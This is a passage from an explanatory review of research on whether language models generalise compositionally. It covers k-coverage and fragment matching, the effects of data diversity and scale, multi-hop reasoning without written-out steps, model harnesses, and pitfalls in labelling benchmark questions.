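In the example, *k* is 2 for Ana's friend and Carla's boss. Dan's teacher fails the second condition because the jobs differ. Without the job column, Ana's friend would match both of the others with a *k* of 1, and the learner would have as much reason to answer "Lisbon" as "Rome".

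Chang and colleagues link any two possible questions that differ only by a swap of *k*-equivalent fragments. The *k*-coverage of a training set is the set of all questions reachable from a training question through any number of these links. It depends only on the data, so researchers can calculate it before training a model. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalisation inside this coverage.

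### Accuracy rises with the strength of the evidence

To test the idea, Chang and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on an artificial two-hop task. Each question has three symbols from a set of 50. One table turns the first two symbols into an intermediate result, and another turns that result and the third symbol into the answer. The researchers filled both tables at random so that a model couldn't exploit regularities such as the order of numbers.

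The training questions drew on 70% of each table's entries, and one set of test questions combined these entries in new ways. The researchers sorted these test questions by the highest *k* at which the training data still covered them. In a model trained on 10,000 questions, accuracy rose strongly with *k*. The model learned questions with a high *k* much sooner, and its accuracy on those with a low *k* was still lower after very long training.

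A *k* of 1 was not enough in practice, although 5,000 training questions already covered all these test questions at that level. One likely reason is that unrelated fragments can match by chance. In random tables with 50 possible answers, two unrelated fragments agree in one shared context one time in 50, but in two shared contexts only one time in 2,500. A learner that compares many fragments can therefore easily be misled by a single match.

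Chang and colleagues also proved how much data a learner of this kind needs. With *n* symbols, the number of training questions must grow roughly as *n<sup>c</sup>*, where

*c* = 2.5 − 0.5/*k*

The number of training questions needed grows as a power of the number of symbols. The exponent is 2 if one shared context is enough and 2.25 if the learner needs two. The measured exponent was 2.26, so the transformer behaved roughly as if it needed two shared contexts. At that rate, doubling the number of symbols requires almost five times as many training questions.

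On questions outside the coverage, which needed a table entry that had never occurred in training, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long the training lasted. The entries were random, so the training data didn't determine the missing ones, and no learner could have done better than guess. The result confirms that the model couldn't work out the answers without having seen those entries in training. It doesn't show that a model would fail outside the coverage when a rule does determine the answer.

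An analysis by cells could sort questions by number of facts and by *k*, with *k* replacing the label "seen" or "novel". The label treats all novel combinations as equally new, whereas *k* measures how much support each question has. If a model matches fragments, accuracy should rise with *k* among questions of the same length. If it has learned a rule, accuracy should be about level once every part of a question is familiar.

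So far, the method works only for sequences of fixed length, and Chang and colleagues leave natural language to future work. The method would also be hard to apply to fine-tuned models, because they were pretrained on a great deal of text, most of which an analyst can't search. A *k* calculated from the fine-tuning data alone would therefore underestimate the support for many questions.

### Right answers beyond the coverage, and special cases within it

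Chang and colleagues name two other ways a model might generalise. It might learn a property of an operation that holds for all inputs, for example that the order of two numbers doesn't matter in addition. Or it might use one operation at several steps, so that what it learns at one step is available at the others. The looped networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on two-hop questions did this when they combined facts that had never been combined in training. A correct answer outside the coverage is therefore much better evidence of a rule than one inside it, provided that the training data determine the answer.

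Even a high score across thousands of new combinations can come from a collection of special cases. In the question "How much older than Ana is Ana's boss?", Ana determines who the boss is, and her own age is also part of the comparison. Ben may have the same boss, but he can't stand in for Ana because his age is different. A learner that swaps fragments therefore gets much less help from its training data on such questions.

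Chang and colleagues built an artificial task with this structure. On the ordinary two-hop task, a transformer went from failing to succeeding completely at around 20,000 training questions. On the new task, it failed to generalise fully even when trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations. After 36,000 passes through the data, it reached 96% on new combinations, but its internal states showed no common representation of the intermediate result. It had formed a separate one for each value of the symbol used in both steps.

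### What the wrong answers resemble

Wrong answers can be more informative than right ones, because they may show which stored fragment a model used. Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models to turn questions about American geography into formal queries in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*. When asked which river flows through a place, the largest T5 model, with 11 billion weights, wrote a query for a river located in that place. The training data contained the query fragment for a river located in a place 51 times, but the correct fragment, for a river running through a place, only 4 times.

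This was typical. In 72% of the model's errors on one set of held-out combinations, the three-token piece the model wrote was more common in training than the correct one. But Qiu and colleagues built this test so that its combinations would differ as much as possible from those in training, so the correct pieces were likely to be rare. Many wrong answers would therefore contain a more common piece even if the model had no preference for common ones.

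Comparison with prompt tuning, which leaves a model's weights unchanged and learns only a short series of numbers to put before each input, strengthens the case. Some prompt-tuned models made more errors than fine-tuned ones, but their outputs agreed less with a simple statistical model of which three-token sequences were common. The tendency to favour common sequences was therefore not an automatic result of the test's design, and seems to come at least partly from fine-tuning.

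Fine-tuned models also reused whole familiar outputs. On the geography questions, some wrong answers were exact copies of queries from the training data. In another dataset, one request was for a Tuesday morning meeting "with my team", which combines a calendar request with a question about who works with whom. The large T5 model created an event titled "Team Meeting" and invited nobody.

Willkomm and colleagues found the same kind of error under tighter control, using invented languages. They showed a network two operations, one that reverses the order of colours and one that keeps it, and gave examples of both ways to combine them in pairs. The network correctly answered every question that applied the reversing operation three times. But in one arrangement of the rules, it got every question wrong that required reversing, then keeping, then reversing again. In 80.5% of these cases, it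 gave the answer that three reversals would have produced.

The network had learned the parts it needed to combine. It reproduced all the examples, and when the researchers asked the two parts of each question separately, it answered both correctly in 98.8% of cases. Its training had also covered both operations and questions of that length. Like T5's habitual "maybe" on the Dyna-bAbI stories, its wrong answers would have been correct for a more familiar question.

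### Two solutions inside one network

A network may also contain a rule and a shortcut at the same time. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained a small transformer from scratch to translate English sentences into Japanese or into logical formulas. In the training data, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam." In the test, they described indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat."

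Kumon and Yanaka tested a network that was almost perfect on ordinary test sentences but got 47% of sentences with a new pattern right in translation and 55% in the formula task. Within it they found a sub-network, a part of the trained network that does better alone, which scored about 91% on both tasks. The search for it used examples of the new pattern, so the result shows that the network contains a working solution, but not that the whole network relies on it.

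They next tested how the sub-network found its answers by deleting specific kinds of information from its internal states. Accuracy fell almost to zero when they deleted everything about how words group into phrases, but it fell much less when they deleted only the information about phrases that describe indirect objects. They argue that a purely compositional solution should have failed completely in the second case, so the sub-network must partly use some other method.

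This last step is open to question, because a network that has learned the general rule that a phrase can describe any noun might not need separate information about indirect objects. Changes during training are further evidence of two solutions, though. In the translation task, the part of the sub-network's performance that didn't depend on grammar stopped changing after about 200 of the 500 passes through the data, while the part that did depend on grammar kept improving.

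An and Du propose a numerical measure of whether a network builds phrases from their parts. They train a small model to predict the network's internal state for a phrase such as "jump twice" from the states for its parts, and measure the prediction error. In small transformers whose training data contained random nonsense words, higher error went with lower accuracy on new commands, and a fitted curve explained 73% of the variation.

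The evidence is thin, because average accuracy varied only between about 42% and 47%. An and Du also define a phrase's state as the average of its words' states, which makes the phrase's state easy to predict from its parts even in a network that doesn't really combine them.

### What each hypothesis predicts

No single score can decide between a general rule and stored fragments, but the two hypotheses predict different patterns:

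| Comparison | General rule | Stored fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with the same number of facts | Similar accuracy on seen and novel combinations | High accuracy on some novel combinations, low on others |
| Questions with more or less support in training (*k*) | Little difference once all the parts are familiar | Accuracy climbs with *k* |
| Rewordings that keep the meaning | The same answer | A different answer when the new wording is less practised |
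| Small edits that change the meaning | The answer changes to match | The old answer often returns |
| Wrong answers | Scattered slips, more of them on long questions | Right answers to a similar, commoner question |

The rows on rewordings and edits follow a test in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), which examined whether models that solved mathematics problems without writing out steps had worked out the answers or remembered them. A model that remembers answers should fail when a problem is reworded. It should also fail when a number in the problem is changed, because it may keep giving the old answer.

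A single pattern can mislead. A model that has learned a general rule may still be less reliable on rare words, which would look like an effect of *k*, and uneven accuracy across cells may only mean that some combinations are harder. These explanations are much less plausible when several patterns support the same conclusion. T5's errors on Dyna-bAbI match the fragment column in three rows: its accuracy is uneven, its answers change when questions are reworded, and it habitually answers "maybe".

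### Results that fit neither hypothesis

Some models generalise further than stored fragments would allow. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tests this with a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The training data left out every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C or a four-number form built on it. After reinforcement learning, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, still used the missing forms. It began using the three-number form before the four-number ones, as if it were building the longer forms from the shorter one.

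A model that only matched whole templates couldn't have done this. But before training, the model could already write expressions of these forms, though it seldom did so for the right puzzles. Training may have taught it when to use them, and it is less clear that it learned to construct new ones.

*A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* (2026) reports a more mixed result. The researchers taught a model new rules with two kinds of training data, and the two resulting versions differed in how well they combined the rules. The researchers then tested both versions on numbers that weren't in the training questions, to check whether either had merely stored answers for particular numbers. Both still applied single rules correctly 87.5% of the time, and the difference in combining rules remained.

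The model did no better on questions whose intermediate product had occurred in training. For one rule, a version of the model got 55.6% of such questions right, against 59.8% of those with a new product. With only 60 questions, the test could easily have missed a moderate advantage for familiar products. Still, the model doesn't seem to have relied only on stored numbers. It usually applied a single rule correctly to the new numbers in this test, as the rule hypothesis predicts, but this didn't guarantee that it could combine the rule with another.

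The small networks trained for a very long time on two-hop facts show a similar split. They can combine facts that appeared in combinations during training, but fail when the second fact did not. They seem to have learned a rule that works for only some of the facts they were trained on.

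## Do more varied data, larger models or written-out reasoning remove the errors?

Models that learn to combine only some of their facts might do better with more varied training data, more weights or the option to write out their steps. Trying each remedy also tests an explanation of the errors. If the training data lacked variety, more varied data should help even when the amount of data stays the same. If the model was too small, a larger one should succeed on the same kind of data. If the model struggles to combine facts in a single pass, the errors should disappear when it writes down each intermediate result.

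### Adding new kinds of phrase

T5's results on Dyna-bAbI suggested that more varied training data helps, but the varied stories differed from the original ones in several ways at once. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) isolated one kind of variety, type diversity, which is the number of different constructions of the same type in a training set. "A cat" and "the mice" are noun phrases with the same construction, while "a cat on a mat" has another. Replacing "cat" with "dog" does not increase type diversity.

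They tested the idea on COGS, using the case that Jabbar and colleagues consider unfair. Phrases such as "on a mat" describe only objects in training, but describe subjects in the test. Moisio and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch and added other constructions one after another, without ever showing the tested one in a subject. Each row below includes the additions above it, and each score is an average over 12 training runs:

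| Added to the training data | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| More sentences of the original kinds | Mary saw a cat on a mat | 1.7% |
| Participles in subjects | a dog eating a bone saw … | 6.2% |
| Participles in objects | … saw a cat chasing a mouse | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | a big dog | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | a mouse that walked | 55.4% |
| Plurals | big dogs | 69.3% |
| Verb tenses | will walk | 73.3% |
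| Two invented constructions | dogs a1 a bone | 92.4% |

The amount of data can't explain the rise, because the training set in the first row has as many words as the largest one. Adding verb tenses makes the sentences more varied but introduces no new kind of noun phrase, and the 4-point gain that came with it could easily be due to chance.

In a preliminary experiment, accuracy was 0.2% when participles such as "eating a bone" appeared only in subjects, and 32.0% when they appeared in both subjects and objects. To pass the test, a network has to learn that any noun phrase that can be an object can also be a subject. The tested combination can be absent from training, but the network needs enough examples of other phrases of the same type in both positions.

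Moisio and colleagues reject the argument that such tests are unfair, on the grounds that people easily understand a familiar kind of phrase in a new role. But their results are also compatible with that argument. Each added construction is further evidence that noun phrases are interchangeable, so the expanded training data may determine the correct answer better than the original data did.

They then compared new words with new structures in 120 versions of SCAN, all about the same size except the least varied one. They held out the verb "jump", a phrase pattern ("opposite", which means turning twice before acting) and a pattern that reorders three phrases. Accuracy rose from about 0–3% with little variety of the relevant type to roughly 60–90% with a lot for all three, so new structures were no harder than new words. Lake and Baroni's networks had failed almost completely on "jump".

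The gains were limited, and added variety could even lower accuracy. Accuracy on "opposite" stopped rising after 60 added phrase patterns, perhaps because the later additions produced longer outputs than the held-out pattern. When the training data already had 90 extra verbs, adding 90 phrase patterns lowered accuracy on "jump" from 93% to 76%, probably because a data set of fixed size then has fewer examples of each verb. On SLOG, a harder benchmark related to COGS, added variety and changes to the output format raised average accuracy only from 27.7% to 47.7%. Networks still got 1.8% of sentences right when a relative clause described the subject.

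These results also make compound divergence, the measure Keysers and colleagues designed to predict failure, harder to interpret. Adding constructions to the training data makes it less like the unchanged test set and so raises the divergence, but here accuracy rose too. A high divergence can mean either that the test is unfamiliar or that the training data is broader than the test.

### Practice in combining skills

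The networks in those experiments had no earlier training. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, tried a similar remedy on pretrained models, which are now dated. They asked models to write a short paragraph that displays several named language skills at once. The fine-tuning texts, which GPT-4 wrote, combined up to three literary or rhetorical skills. The test used other skills, such as logic and common sense, which had appeared in the fine-tuning data only one at a time. The results for Llama 2 13B were:

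| Skills to combine | Before fine-tuning | After texts with one skill each | After texts with one to three skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 46% | 87% | 96% |
| Two | 28% | 43% | 78% |
| Three | 4% | 5% | 37% |
| Four | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Five | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Practising single skills made the model much better at each one but hardly helped it combine three. Practising combinations did help, even with skills the model had never practised together. If the model had displayed each skill independently 96% of the time, it would have succeeded on 88% of the three-skill paragraphs and 82% of the five-skill ones, but it did worse than this. Part of the shortfall may come from the test's length limit, which is two sentences for three skills and four for five.

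### Different sequences with the same effect

Varied data can also raise scores without teaching a model to combine anything. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of operations, such as sorting or keeping only the vowels, to short strings of letters. "Direct" models learned to give only the final result, and "step-by-step" models learned to write the result of every operation.

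As in the grid puzzles that Capone studied, different sequences of operations can have the same effect. For example, sorting and then keeping the vowels gives the same string as keeping the vowels and then sorting. The researchers therefore built another version in which each operation replaced letters according to its own random table, so that no two sequences did the same thing. In this version, direct models got none of the held-out sequences right, even with only two operations, while step-by-step models were almost perfect.

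With the ordinary string operations, direct models sometimes scored 70–100% on held-out sequences. Pruthi and colleagues then controlled how many test sequences shared an effect with a training sequence. Accuracy was 4% when none did and 70% when all did.

The first figure depends on a broad definition of "the same effect". The researchers grouped two sequences together if they gave the same result on as few as 1% of random inputs. When they required agreement on 95% of inputs, accuracy was 84% on the sequences that supposedly shared no effect with the training data. A test that only checks whether the exact sequence occurred in training could therefore greatly overestimate how well a direct model combines operations.

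Pruthi and colleagues found the same pattern in a fine-tuned model, Google's Gemma 3 1B. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of computer programs. With the same number of examples, accuracy improved substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs that did the same job as the test programs, but only minimally when it didn't. They acknowledge that real programs differ in too many ways for this to prove that shared effects caused the whole gain.

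Step-by-step models can handle a sequence with a new effect, but they have a different weakness. They depend on what the researchers call module coverage, which is how well the training data covers the positions and neighbours of each operation. One measure of the mismatch is

*D*<sub>pos</sub> = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *q*<sub>*ij*</sub> log(*q*<sub>*ij*</sub> / *p*<sub>*ij*</sub>)

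where *n* is the length of the sequence, and *p*<sub>*ij*</sub> and *q*<sub>*ij*</sub> are the shares of training and test sequences that have operation *i* in position *j*. It is zero when every operation is equally common in each position in both sets. As the mismatch grew, accuracy fell steadily for both kinds of model. Step-by-step models also did well on sequences close to the trained length and much worse on others, where the operations occurred in unfamiliar positions.

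A direct model must therefore be trained on the overall effect of a combination, while a step-by-step model must be trained on each operation in about the right places. The translation tasks that Moisio and colleagues used are closer to the step-by-step case, because each part of the sentence has a matching piece in the output. This may be why more varied data helped so much in those tasks, while direct models scored zero with random tables however the sequences were mixed.

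### When size is enough

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) argue that ordinary networks learn to combine parts if both the network and the data are large enough. They worked mainly with multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler than transformers. Each task is a function that combines up to *K* modules from a set of *M*. The number of tasks grows roughly as *M<sup>K</sup>*, so memorising them all soon becomes impractical.

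With 16 modules and up to three in each task, large networks reached an *R*² of 0.95–1.00 on tasks absent from training. An *R*² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always predicting the average. The number of training tasks the networks needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks.

A proof by Redhardt and colleagues helps explain why larger networks need not memorise. It shows that a network can compute every task in such a family to within an error ε using a number of neurons that grows only as 1/√ε + *M*. With many modules, the general solution is therefore far smaller than a list of all the tasks.

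The result holds only if every module occurs in training and the modules don't fall into separate groups that never occur together. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports a similar condition for image models, whose accuracy dropped by 27–95% on unseen combinations. Training on more varied combinations solved the problem, but adding more images of the same combinations didn't.

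The tasks also differ from questions with several hops. Redhardt and colleagues build a task by adding the modules' weights together, so no module depends on another's result. In a two-hop question, the second step depends on the bridge entity that the first step produces.

*Physics of Language Models* tests a deliberately simple form of this kind of dependence with questions about birth years. The prompt gives three people's birth years, then three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and the model must complete a sentence with Bob's birth year. Even the transformers with eight billion weights scored only about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing among the three years.

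These were base models, which had not been fine-tuned. *Physics of Language Models* argues that fine-tuning tends to sharpen skills a model already has and struggles to add missing ones. In an earlier experiment in the series, a model pretrained only on error-free mathematics couldn't learn to correct mistakes unless fine-tuning lasted about as long as the original training. The paper therefore recommends putting two-hop examples into the training text early, though it accepts that larger models may learn the skill without them.

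Older evidence gives less reason to expect that making fine-tuned models larger will remove their errors. Qiu and colleagues tested models of up to 540 billion weights on translating questions into formal queries. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) reports that performance in these tests stayed flat or fell as fine-tuned models got larger, but rose with size for models that learned from examples in the prompt. Even so, the largest models with examples in the prompt generally did worse than much smaller fine-tuned ones.

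### How many hops can the largest models manage at once?

Much larger models can answer two-hop questions from memory in a single pass, which the eight-billion-weight models mostly couldn't do. In the newest measurements, from *ImplicitHop* (October 2026), large open models answered 37–64% of these questions.

For leading closed models, the most recent detailed figures are from January 2026. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The models had to answer immediately from facts in their weights:

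| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, all the models were at or near chance, which was below 5%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so current scores are probably higher. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt had to use a workaround and count answers that came with reasoning as wrong.

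The companies don't publish the sizes of these models, and their training data and methods also changed, so the improvement can't be credited to size alone. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 did worse on this test than Opus 4. The scores for Claude and Gemini in the table come from prompts that added filler after the question: the numbers from 1 to 300, which carry no information about the answer. Without the filler, Gemini scored lower, at 46% and 18%. This suggests that the models are limited partly by how much computation they can do before answering.

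Greenblatt found that models could add up the answers to several separate questions more easily than they could follow a chain with the same number of facts, where each step depends on the one before. Chains were also much easier when the prompt contained the facts. When given tables of every possible fact and several copies of the question, Claude Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones.

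Making models larger has not yet fixed their failure to combine facts learned separately through fine-tuning. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned several models on invented people, and GPT-4o, one of the leading models of its time, also failed to join two new facts in a single pass. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that scale alone doesn't solve the problem. The looped networks and LEGIBLE improved accuracy by changing how a model stores or reuses facts, without making it larger.

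### One long question as several short ones

Writing out the steps avoids this problem. Asked when Ana's closest friend was born, a model first writes that Ana's closest friend is Ben. "Ben" is now part of the text it reads, so it then only has to answer the single-fact question "When was Ben born?"

The random tables cleanly test this explanation. Small transformers of the same design learned the same operations. Those that gave only the final result got every new sequence wrong, while those that wrote out intermediate results got nearly all of them right. The first group therefore failed because it had to combine the operations internally, not because the sequences were too complicated for a network of that size.

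Written-out reasoning can't supply a fact the model lacks. It replaces one difficult step with several easier ones, but the model must choose the right steps, and each can go wrong. The models in the AgentCoMa test wrote out their reasoning, but the typical model still failed on many questions whose parts it could solve. Everything the model writes also adds to the text it has to read before the next step, which matters most in long tasks.

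### Giving each step its own prompt

One way to keep that text short is to let a program divide the task among separate calls to the model. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) studied such programs, called harnesses, in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*. A harness decides what each call reads and carries out the model's instructions. In their main design, the recursive language model, the harness keeps a long document outside the prompt. The main model writes code that cuts the document into pieces and sends each to a fresh call, then combines the replies.

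The recursive harness is meant to give each model call a familiar kind of input, even when the whole task is new. For instance, a model that can label the questions in a short passage can handle a document eight times as long by making more calls of the same size. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab trained a 30-billion-weight model by reinforcement learning on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With the harness, scores on the long tasks closely followed scores on the short ones. Without it, the model often did better on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones.

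Learning how to divide one task helped much less with tasks of a different structure. On eight harder benchmarks, the average scores of a 27-billion-weight model were:

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 30.5 |
| With the recursive harness | 46.1 |
| Harness, after training on short tasks | 48.5 |
| Harness, after training on imitations of each benchmark | 58.5 |

Training on short tasks added only 2.4 points, because few of them required dividing the work in the same way as the benchmarks. The larger gain came from artificial tasks that the researchers designed to require the same strategies, so the model still needed to practise those strategies.

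The trained model was also tested on chains of four tasks, where each correct answer unlocked the next task. The tasks came from a set of 87 that it solved 97.5% of the time. If the tasks didn't affect each other, it should have completed about 90% of the chains. It completed 55.2%, even though it had two attempts at each task.

Selecting tasks on which the model had done well makes the 97.5% a little too high, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points. By default, the model solved all four tasks in one continuous record, so by the fourth it had a long history unlike anything in its training. After Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab trained it to solve one task and pass the rest to a new model call, it completed 77.5% of the chains. Telling it to do so without this training lowered the score to 47.2%.

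### The errors that remain

Which errors remain depends largely on whether the model can write out its reasoning before it answers. Small transformers that must answer at once still fail on combinations whose overall effect is new, even with more varied training data and more weights. Fine-tuned models, including some as capable as GPT-4o, also fail to combine newly taught facts when they must answer at once. Both problems mostly disappear when the model writes out its steps, so they matter mainly when it has no time or room to do so.

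Large models trained on varied data still make three kinds of error when they write out their reasoning. They get a question wrong when they lack one of the facts it requires. They also make small mistakes that add up over long chains of reasoning, especially when the facts are far apart in a long text. Models trained specifically to reason make these mistakes too, though far less often on simple chains. Finally, models can choose the wrong steps for an unfamiliar kind of question, even when they could carry out each correct step. The evidence for this third error comes mostly from open models and from models older than the current leaders.

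## What can such an analysis not show?

Researchers label each test question by its supporting facts and by whether that combination of facts occurred in training. Conclusions about which errors remain depend on these labels, and either label can be wrong. Even when both are correct, the analysis shows which questions a model gets wrong but does not explain why.

### Which facts did the model use?

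A generator or a human annotator lists facts that are enough to answer a question, but the model may have used others. Take the story "John went to the kitchen. Mary went to the kitchen. John gave Mary the ball. Where is the ball?" A generator might list the second and third sentences. A model could instead use the first and third, reasoning that Mary must be in the kitchen because John is there and people hand things over in person. Both lines of reasoning are valid. When one is shorter than the other, the question could belong to either of two cells.

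*REALHOP* (2026), an audit of multi-hop questions, distinguishes two ways in which a fact can be necessary. A fact is conceptually necessary if the answer can't be worked out from the rest of the text, and behaviourally necessary if the model answers correctly with it but wrongly without it. Suppose a story reads "Mary picked up the ball. Mary went to the kitchen." and the question is where the ball is. Without the first sentence, a reader can't know, but a model may still answer "the kitchen" because the story mentions no other room. The first sentence is then conceptually but not behaviourally necessary.

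Researchers can find such cases by removing facts. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) asked each two-fact question twice, leaving out a different supporting fact each time, and kept the answer the model was more confident in. If that answer was right, the model could have reached it without connecting the facts. For example, one question asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. If only one sentence in the text gives a date for a country's independence, a model can answer "India" without knowing when the Cold War started. XLNet, a leading model of the time, scored 71.9 out of 100 on HotpotQA, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, but only 17.5 of those points depended on connecting facts.

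This test gets harsher as questions need more facts. Trivedi and colleagues count a question against the model if any way of dividing its facts into two groups yields the right answer. There are 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> − 1 ways to divide *n* facts, which is one way for two facts and seven ways for four. A long question gives the model more chances to be right by luck, so the test could make a model look worse at connecting facts in long questions than it is.

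Removing one fact at a time can also miss facts that the model relies on. *CUE-R* (2026) removed one or both of two supporting passages for 51 HotpotQA questions. On seven questions, the model kept its answer when either passage alone was removed but failed when both were. The paper calls these passages jointly necessary, but the pattern fits redundancy better, because removing either passage would have changed the answer if the model had needed both.

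Altering a fact is usually more informative than removing it, because a model that uses the fact should then give a particular new answer. If "Mary went to the kitchen" becomes "Mary went to the garden", the model should answer "the garden". *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses a careful version of this test. The prompt lists facts about invented entities, so the model can't rely on memory, and each question chains two to six of them. For every hop, the researchers changed the one fact that settles it and made sure the other facts still led to a definite answer.

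When it uses real facts, this kind of test also shows whether a model answers from the text or from memory. *CRiT-QA* (2026) replaced true paragraphs with invented ones that contradict them. Accuracy fell, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of overriding memorised knowledge.

Some facts can't be altered cleanly. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), researchers tried to change one passage in each of 7,276 cases from three sets of questions, and produced a version that passed their checks in 71% of cases. In the story about John and Mary, for example, if Mary goes to the garden instead, John can't hand her the ball in the kitchen. Questions with several valid routes may be especially hard to alter, so these tests could leave out many of the questions whose labels are least reliable.

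Counting the facts listed for a question can also misrepresent the reasoning it needs. *PRISM* (2026) checked 50 randomly chosen questions that LoCoMo, a benchmark about long conversations, labels as multi-hop. Only three of them (6%, 95% interval 2% to 17%) required the model to link two statements through an unnamed bridge.

*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) offers one remedy by counting the hops in a model's written reasoning separately from those in the annotated solution. But a model may not have used the steps it wrote to reach its answer, so it is still useful to alter the facts and check whether the answer changes.

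### Was the combination really new?

Researchers can be sure a combination is new to a model only if they know what the model was trained on. They know this for a small network trained from scratch, but a fine-tuned model was first trained on a vast amount of text, which its developers seldom publish. That text may already contain the supposedly new combination. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call this problem combination leakage in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*.

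Invented words make such leakage less likely. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, replaced familiar words in three data sets with meaningless strings of letters. Accuracy dropped sharply for models pretrained on ordinary text, but not for models trained from scratch. The pretrained models had probably benefited from having been trained on the original words. But the strings may also be harder for them to process for reasons unrelated to combining.

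Another partial remedy is to search public text for the combination, as Yang and colleagues did for people and answers that appear in the same document. The search can miss rewordings, and the model may have been trained on text that was not searched. When neither remedy is possible, the accurate label is "absent from the fine-tuning data" rather than "novel".

Xu and colleagues propose a test that avoids the problem by not splitting the data. They show the model every example and ask it to write a program that reproduces them. In their task, each input is a string of four letters with two possible letters in each position, so there are 16 possible strings. The output is a four-by-four grid of dots and stars, and each letter determines four of the 16 squares.

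The score depends on how large a table the program needs. A program that has captured the rule needs eight entries, one for each letter, and each entry links one letter to four squares. The size is 8 × (1 + 4) = 40. A program that merely lists the examples needs 16 entries, each linking four letters to 16 squares, so its size is 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. Every wrong grid adds 20. If *L* is the total, then

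score = 100 × (320 − *L*) / (320 − 40)

with the result kept between 0 and 100. The full rule scores 100 and a plain list scores 0.

OpenAI's o3-mini, now an old model, averaged 96 when each letter controlled a row of the grid, in order. It averaged 57 when each letter controlled a two-by-two block, 27 when each controlled a column, and 1 when each controlled four random squares. Its programs for the random squares still reproduced almost every grid correctly, so their accuracy alone would not have shown that they were little more than lists.

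But the rule a model writes may not be the one it uses to answer. Xu and colleagues also gave models eight of the examples and asked for the grids of unseen strings. On the two-by-two blocks, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 got 87% right, although its programs had averaged a score of only 2. QwQ-Plus, an Alibaba model, got 10% right on the columns, although its programs had scored 23. Across models, accuracy on unseen strings was not significantly correlated with program scores.

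The method also required Xu and colleagues to use hand-made rules to turn programs into tables, and they tested it only on a toy task. Because the examples are in the prompt, the test measures what a model can work out from them, not what it learned from fine-tuning.

### Cells that hide another difference

Questions with the same number of facts can differ in other ways that affect difficulty. For example, Debnath and Roy Choudhury (2026), in *PĀṆINI*, trained a small transformer to predict a robot's movements from a sequence of actions such as approaching, grasping and lifting. The average squared error over five training runs was 0.061 on familiar sequences and 0.012 on orders of actions that were absent from training, which should have had the larger error.

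Sequence length was the first suspected explanation, because the familiar sequences had three, four or five actions and the new ones had four or eight. But comparing only sequences of four actions made the result harder to explain, because the error was 0.1705 on familiar sequences and 0.0118 on new ones, more than 14 times as large.

One unusually hard action made the familiar patterns harder than the new ones. The only familiar pattern with four actions included turning a tool around an axis chosen at random for each scene, and none of the new patterns included this rotation. Sequences with the rotation had an error of 0.1806, compared with 0.0010 for those without it. Debnath and Roy Choudhury recommend including a pattern with a rotation among the new sequences too, so that both groups are equally hard.

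Here the hidden difference made new combinations look easier, but in a test of a language model it could just as well make them look harder. For example, the new questions in a cell might have longer stories or more decoy facts than the seen ones, and standardising by length wouldn't correct for this. Building each cell from several templates and comparing accuracy between them helps, because with only one template the effect of the combination can't be separated from the effects of the template's other features.

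A stronger check is to train a second copy of the model on data that includes the held-out combinations. If the second copy still does worse on those cells than on the others, their questions are probably harder even without the novelty. The difference between the two copies' scores on the same cell is then a better estimate of the effect of novelty than the gap between cells.

### Sixty cells and three false alarms

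An analysis that compares seen and novel questions in each of 60 cells can find gaps that are due to chance. Suppose that novelty has no effect, and the analyst calls a gap real if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. On average, 60 × 0.05 = 3 cells will pass this test by luck. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95%.

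The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With 60 comparisons, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0008, and a gap must be about 3.3 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. This prevents most false alarms, but it also misses real gaps of moderate size, especially in cells with few questions.

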